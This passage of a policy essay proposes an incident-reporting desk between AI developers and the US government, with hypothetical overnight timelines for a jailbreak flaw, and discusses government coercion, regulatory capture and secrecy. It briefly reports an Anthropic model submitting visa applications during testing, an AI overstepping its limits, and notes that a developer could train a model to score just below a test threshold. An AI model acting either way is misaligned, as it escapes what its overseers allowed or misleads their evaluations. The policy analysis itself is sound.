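| Midnight | Testers try variations on the technique | The bureau's head invokes the exception and asks Anthropic to suspend Fable within an hour |
| Friday, 1 am | Testing continues | Anthropic suspends Fable, or an emergency order requires it to |
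| 3 am | Testers find nothing worse and draft their result | The desk warns hospitals and the software's maker |
| 7 am | Testers report a minor flaw to both sides | Engineers begin work on a fix |
| 8 am | The bureau's head records that a filter is enough | Anthropic tells customers what has happened and when it will next report |
| 1 pm | Fable is running, and Anthropic has set a date for a better filter | Testers try to break the first version of the fix |
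| Monday, 1 am | No order exists | Any order lapses unless the bureau has justified it in writing |

If the flaw is minor, customers keep both models and the government still gets its safeguard. If it is serious, Fable goes offline about 16 hours before the real letter arrived. Mythos 5, which only trusted partners could use, could probably keep running in either case, because a way around Fable's safeguards had little to do with it.

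The replay depends on several people behaving well. Rasser reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Chief executives who know cabinet secretaries will keep calling them, so the secretaries' staff would have to pass such reports to the desk. The government would need testers with access to the model to be available at 11 pm. An official who wanted to make an example of Anthropic could ignore the result, though the log would show that the official had seen it.

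If the testers also have no clear answer by 8 am, Anthropic should suspend the affected feature for a day while they keep testing, because a short pause does much less damage than an open-ended one. This will happen more often with biology, because nobody can check overnight whether laboratory instructions work, whereas a tester can run a software attack in that time. For biological flaws, a developer should normally suspend the feature first and test afterwards.

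### The Pentagon dispute, replayed

The same design would have helped much less in the dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Suppose Anthropic and the Pentagon had signed an incident agreement along with their contract in July 2025.

Three things would probably have gone differently. The agreement would have stated that Anthropic's duty officers could ask questions and give warnings but could not grant or refuse permission during an operation, so Emil Michael would have had less reason to think the company wanted an "approval role". An Anthropic executive's question about the use of Claude in a military operation would have gone to the Department's desk instead of a software vendor, with a note in the log that the company had no objection. At a technical review in the autumn or winter, engineers would have explained that Anthropic could not alter or switch off a model already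 installed in the Department's systems, and Michael's office would have heard this well before he wrote his memorandum.

The message form might also have made a difference, because someone in the Department would have had to name the mildest step that met its concern and explain why changing suppliers, which Anthropic had offered to help with, was not enough. That explanation would have been useful to Congress and the courts even if it changed nobody's mind.

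The disagreement over terms would have remained, since neither side had misunderstood the other. No official below Pete Hegseth could have held back a measure he had threatened in person, and nobody could have held back President Trump's post. The fear of tampering with future models would also have remained, though a promise of notice before withdrawal and agreed tests of each update might have reduced it. The contract would probably still have ended. The best realistic outcome was an ordinary termination and a handover to another supplier, and only if Hegseth had preferred to end the contract quietly.

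### Does a notice period keep a dangerous model running?

It can, for up to twelve hours, if a flaw is serious and nobody recognizes it sooner. An attacker who already knows the technique could do real damage in that time.

An interim filter reduces the danger without taking the model away from everyone. In the earlier worked example, a filter that prevented half the daily harm would make asking worthwhile for about 26 hours instead of about 13. The deadline is also a maximum. In the grave version of the replay, the official acts after four hours because the testers have found something alarming. In reality, the government had no notice period to respect in June, and it still took most of a day to send its letter. It spent much of that time arguing with Anthropic, when a joint test could have been running.

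Officials may instead call every flaw imminent. The Pentagon did not give Anthropic the 30 days that the 2018 act normally allows, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion. A court is unlikely to second-guess an official's urgent judgement about a possible attack on hospitals, and perhaps it shouldn't. A 72-hour limit on orders is a better safeguard than court review, because an official who exaggerates must produce evidence in that time or the order lapses.

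Officials who have to sign a written finding may also make the opposite mistake and wait too long for more proof, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did. The quarterly review should therefore look for flaws that testers called minor but attackers later used, as well as needless shutdowns. An official who invoked the exception on good evidence should not be penalized if the flaw later proves harmless.

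## Can a private channel be used for pressure or favour?

An incident agreement would put companies in regular private contact with officials who have power over them. Officials could use those conversations to make threats they would not put in writing, or they could be lenient with a company they have come to like, and other companies and the public might never find out.

### Requests backed by threats

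The main US cases on informal government pressure concern speech. In the late 1950s, a Rhode Island commission began writing to book distributors about titles it considered unsuitable for the young. It had no power to ban books or prosecute anyone, but its letters mentioned that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited afterwards to ask what the distributor had done. A wholesaler named Silverstein stopped selling the titles. In *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship. Although Silverstein was legally free to ignore the letters, the Court explained that people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution (extract in *American Constitutionalism*, Oxford University Press).

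The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the question in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to treat the insurer Lloyd's of London leniently over unrelated violations if it cut ties with gun groups. The justices ruled unanimously that this would be unlawful if true. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that an official "cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly".

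Officials may still try to persuade. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) distinguishes attempts to "convince" from attempts to "coerce". To tell them apart, judges look at the official's power over the recipient, the wording and tone of the message, how the recipient understood it, and whether it mentioned bad consequences, according to the legal archive Oyez. The NRA won on the principle, but an appeals court dismissed its suit in 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

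Four weeks after the Vullo decision, the court made hidden pressure harder to challenge. Two states and five social media users had sued federal officials for pressing platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The justices held, six to three, that the plaintiffs had no standing to seek an injunction, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murthy v. Missouri*. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Murthy v. Missouri* explains that the platforms had long had their own reasons for removing posts they judged false, so the users could not easily show that the government was to blame. The court did not decide whether the pressure was coercive. Sperry's *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?* (2024) concluded that "challenging backdoor censorship just got a lot harder". *SCOTUS Finds No Standing for Plaintiffs in Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), by the privacy group EPIC, pointed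 out as a benefit that officials could again warn platforms about misinformation campaigns.

A developer that an official threatens directly could show harm more easily than those users could, but its customers would have the same problem as the users. In June 2026, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. A customer who wanted the model would have had to show that OpenAI would not have held it back without the request.

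### Emil Michael's warning

In October 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said that the government could use export controls against AI companies that do not cooperate with it. The interview appeared in The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, summarizes it. Michael cited past limits on exporting encryption as a precedent and mentioned enforcement by the Justice Department as another option. As proof that the government would act, he said it had taken no more than two hours to impose controls on Anthropic once the company declined to withdraw Fable. (By Anthropic's account, officials set a deadline of about 2:30 pm that day, and the letter arrived nearly three hours later.)

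Michael's new job makes the warning more serious. He is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, and is responsible for its relations with developers and the system they use to report incidents. A developer that reports a jailbreak will therefore report it to an official who has publicly said how the government may punish companies.

Much of Michael's statement looks coercive under the Vullo factors. He named a severe consequence and gave an example. Developers have also taken such threats seriously. PYMNTS, citing Politico, reported that industry representatives were already wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it responded with export controls. One adviser to large developers told Politico that it felt like "walking on eggshells". Michael's formal power over developers is weaker evidence of coercion, because the Commerce Department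 issues the letters.

But the Vullo rule protects speech, and nobody has a constitutional right to sell a dangerous product. If "cooperate" means fixing a serious jailbreak, Michael was only warning companies that the government might use its legal powers, much as a food inspector might. If it means dropping public criticism of the administration, or changing what a model says about the president, the threat would be unlawful. Judge Lin had already ruled in August that the Pentagon punished Anthropic partly for its criticism. Michael did not define "cooperate" clearly enough for a developer to know which he meant. In the same interview he criticized AI companies that call for regulation, so a cautious company might decide that even lobbying for a new law was risky.

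The threat also matters when no speech is involved. Lawyers disagree about whether letting a foreigner use a model over the internet counts as an export. If a company withdraws its model after a phone call, no court gets to rule on the question, and the government benefits from a power it may not have. HSF Kramer put "voluntary" in quotation marks when describing the June review framework because the framework was backed by the threat of immediate export controls.

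The government has a good reason to keep such tools available. A company that faces no consequences can acknowledge every warning and fix nothing, as Silicon Valley Bank did for more than a year. According to CEPA, a think tank, the White House called the June controls "a last resort". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Fortune (2026) that the government was right to act on what it believed was an urgent risk, but that an export control was its only regulatory tool. On that view, officials need more tools, including milder ones, so that a disagreement over a small flaw does not carry the threat of a worldwide shutdown.

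Michael also made his threat in a recorded interview. A hint in a private call would have been worse, because courts, Congress and rival companies could not have heard it.

### When officials know a company too well

Regulatory capture happens when officials start to serve the industry they oversee. It rarely requires a bribe. An official who speaks to the same engineers every week learns to see problems as they do, may hope to work for their company one day, and would find it awkward to shut down their product.

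The disputes of 2026 are poor evidence that private channels lead agencies to favour developers. Anthropic was in regular contact with half a dozen agencies in June, and the government still restricted its models within a day of Amazon's call. British officials worked alongside Huawei's staff for nine years and kept publishing harsh reports. But in these cases officials acted or complained, whereas an agency that quietly overlooked a flaw would leave nothing for a journalist or a judge to find.

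Dependence on a product may affect officials more than friendship does. The National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model in April while its parent department was fighting the company in court. When an agency's analysts rely on a model, its officials have their own reason to hope that a reported flaw is minor.

The administration is also giving companies a large part in policing themselves. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers have a similar body, but the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it and has the power, granted by Congress, to overrule it. The Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence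 Force* (Stan, 2026).

Scott Kupor, a technology investor who helps lead the task force, defends this approach in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), arguing that fixed rules would soon be out of date. He and other officials believe that outside audits and direct reports to company boards have serious consequences under securities law, comparable to those of government oversight. A board that hides a bad audit from investors can face expensive lawsuits. But securities law protects investors, so a flaw that endangers hospitals without hurting the share price would give them little to sue over.

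### Who gets into the room

The complaints about exclusion centre on the framework for reviewing new models, which the administration finished in August and has not published. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies attended the briefing. Smaller developers and those that release open models worry that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Companies that work with open models do not know whether they could submit one for review. Most companies also do not know which "trusted partners" get the most powerful models early.

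Critics with very different politics share the complaint. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, said, "If only tech companies know what’s in the rulebook, it doesn’t work." Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that usually opposes regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to take over the work so that the public can see and question it.

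The closest thing to an official reason for withholding the framework is a provision in the June order that lets the government classify the tests that decide which models the framework covers. There is a sensible case for classifying the tests, since a published threshold for hacking skill could show foreign governments what the National Security Agency can measure, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. But these reasons do not explain why the rest of the framework should be secret. An adversary would learn little from knowing how a company applies for review, who can see its model during the review, or how it can object to the result.

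Leaving small developers out is not always unfair. Few companies build models capable enough to worry the National Security Agency, and a company with twenty employees may be glad to avoid a month of review. Nolan points out that excluding open models could help companies trying to catch up. The exclusion also covers the Chinese open models that worry Washington most, although their makers are very unlikely to volunteer for an American review.

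Favouritism is a greater risk when officials decide who may use a model. In June, the Commerce Department authorized the release of Anthropic's restricted models to specific trusted partners, according to Mayer Brown. A company left out of such a release has to compete, or defend its network, without a tool its rivals have. The warning that led to the restrictions came from Amazon, which CEPA notes is both an investor in Anthropic and a competitor. Nothing suggests Amazon acted in bad faith, but a private channel would let a less honest company report a rival's flaws and keep quiet about its own.

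### What secrecy hides, and from whom

Classification affects Congress, the courts and the public differently. Members of Congress can read classified material, but most of their staff cannot, and a member who finds something wrong may be unable to say so publicly. The supply-chain statutes require agencies to notify congressional committees, but Hegseth's letters about Anthropic left out the required discussion of milder steps. Public criticism might have forced him to provide it.

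Judges can read secret evidence in private, but the company's lawyers may never see it. Nobody in the courtroom can then point out a mistake, such as the Pentagon's belief that Anthropic could switch off a model already installed in the Pentagon's systems. The public sees the least. Three days after the June letter, Rozenshtein could assess the government's legal authority, which he thought plausible, but had to describe the facts as murky.

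Low publicity helped the American and Soviet navies because an admiral could admit a pilot's mistake without embarrassing his country. AI engineers need the same freedom. But the navies kept only their discussions of particular incidents private, and the 1972 agreement that set their rules was public. The administration has kept the rules of its review private as well as the discussions.

The two navies also mainly endangered each other, whereas a flaw in a model can harm a hospital and a shutdown can harm thousands of customers, none of whom takes part in the private talks. Unlike the navies, AI developers compete for customers and have a First Amendment right to criticize the government. Citizens also have a stronger claim to know what their government asks of a company whose model they use to write and look things up than they had to know how close a destroyer came to a Soviet cruiser.

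### The legal protection that candour needs

Whether a company reports its own mistakes depends partly on the consequences it expects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer finds that its model has broken into another company's network. It expects 10 units of harm from fines, lawsuits and bad publicity if it tells the government. If it stays silent, there is a 20% chance that somebody finds out, which would cause it 40 units of harm. The expected harm from silence is 0.2 × 40 = 8 units, which is less than 10, so a selfish company would stay silent.

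The government can change that decision by increasing what the company expects to lose by staying silent or reducing what it loses by reporting honestly. If the loss from being caught rises to 60, the expected loss from silence is 12 and the company reports. It also reports if the loss from honesty falls to 5.

The task force has begun with threats. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its leaders' warning that "delayed notification" and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, which prompted the task force's first action. Such threats may speed up reports of incidents that companies already know about. They may also discourage companies from looking for incidents, because a developer that never reads its agents' logs won't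 find any to report.

Making honesty cheaper takes law. The closest existing model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share signs of a cyber threat with the government or with each other. It covers most of what a duty desk would need:

- **Lawsuits and antitrust:** Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that the law shields companies from liability for sharing, including under antitrust law. Competitors could compare notes on a jailbreak under such a rule. It should not cover an agreement among them to delay their products, so each company would have to decide for itself what to do about the flaw.
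- **Public records:** The act exempts shared threat information from federal and state public-records requests. Without that exemption, a journalist or a rival might obtain a description of an unfixed flaw.
- **Punishment:** Governments may not use the shared information to regulate a company's lawful activities or take enforcement action against them. The word "lawful" leaves a gap, since an agency may claim that the reported conduct broke the law.

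The act was written for ordinary computer networks. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that the act's definitions could already cover much of what is needed for AI. He still wants Congress to add newer problems, such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. Evidence that a model can help design a biological virus would probably fall outside the act.

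The act may also lapse within days. Its long-term authorization expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. A stopgap keeps the protections in place until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension to 2035. They hope to attach it to the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Another short renewal looks more likely. As of 30 November, Congress expected to pass another stopgap budget lasting into February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*), and earlier stopgaps have extended the act too.

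Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the act, is blocking a long-term renewal because he fears the kind of pressure at issue in Murthy. He wants an amendment that would make it illegal for officials to threaten social media companies over what their users say. His worry is reasonable, and a similar clause would suit an agreement with AI developers. Meanwhile, companies have to plan around a law that may lapse every few months. Daniel has not seen "too much change" among companies that already share information, but he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers, a group that would include most AI developers.

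Aviation offers another model. American pilots can report their own errors to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator may not use the reports to punish them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. The system works partly because NASA cannot take away a pilot's licence. An AI incident desk would be easier to trust if Michael did not run it. Removing names would help much less. Only about six American companies build frontier models, so most officials could guess which one had sent a report.

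### Safeguards

The log proposed for the duty desk could limit all four dangers if it recorded requests and favours as well as flaws.

| Danger | Safeguard | What it would not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | An official who mentions a penalty must log the request and the legal power behind it | A threat over dinner, or on social media |
| Capture | Separate officials handle daily contact and enforcement, and an outsider reviews cases in which the agency did nothing | An agency's dependence on a company's models |
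| Exclusion | Public rules let in any developer whose model meets the threshold, and the log names rivals who send warnings | The advantage of having lawyers and friends in Washington |
| Secrecy | The government publishes requests after a fixed delay and gives the classified parts to Congress sooner | Officials who classify too much |

Someone outside the agency has to check the log. Inspectors general are well suited to this because they can read classified records and question staff. For example, the Justice Department's inspector general worked out how the FBI had failed to find its own way into an iPhone. But a president can dismiss an inspector general, so senior members of both parties on the relevant congressional committees should also receive the log. A company should be able to complain to them without first telling the agency.

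Equal access would be easy to provide. The government could publish the message form, the duty desk's number and the rules for joining, even if it kept the test scores secret. Small developers could share an overnight duty officer through a trade association, and the government could accept their models for review on request. When officials let only some organizations use a restricted model, they should publish the criteria and let others apply.

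Publication needs a delay, because a description of an unfixed flaw would help attackers. Security researchers commonly give a software company 90 days before they publish their findings, and a similar period after a model's release or repair would suit most reports. Requests from officials could stay private for a year. The published record should give the date, the request, the legal power the official cited and what the company did. If it included every message, officials and engineers would stop writing things down and use the telephone. Engineers' accounts of their own mistakes could stay private for longer, as the admirals' did, but anyone whose systems a model had damaged should hear about it at once.
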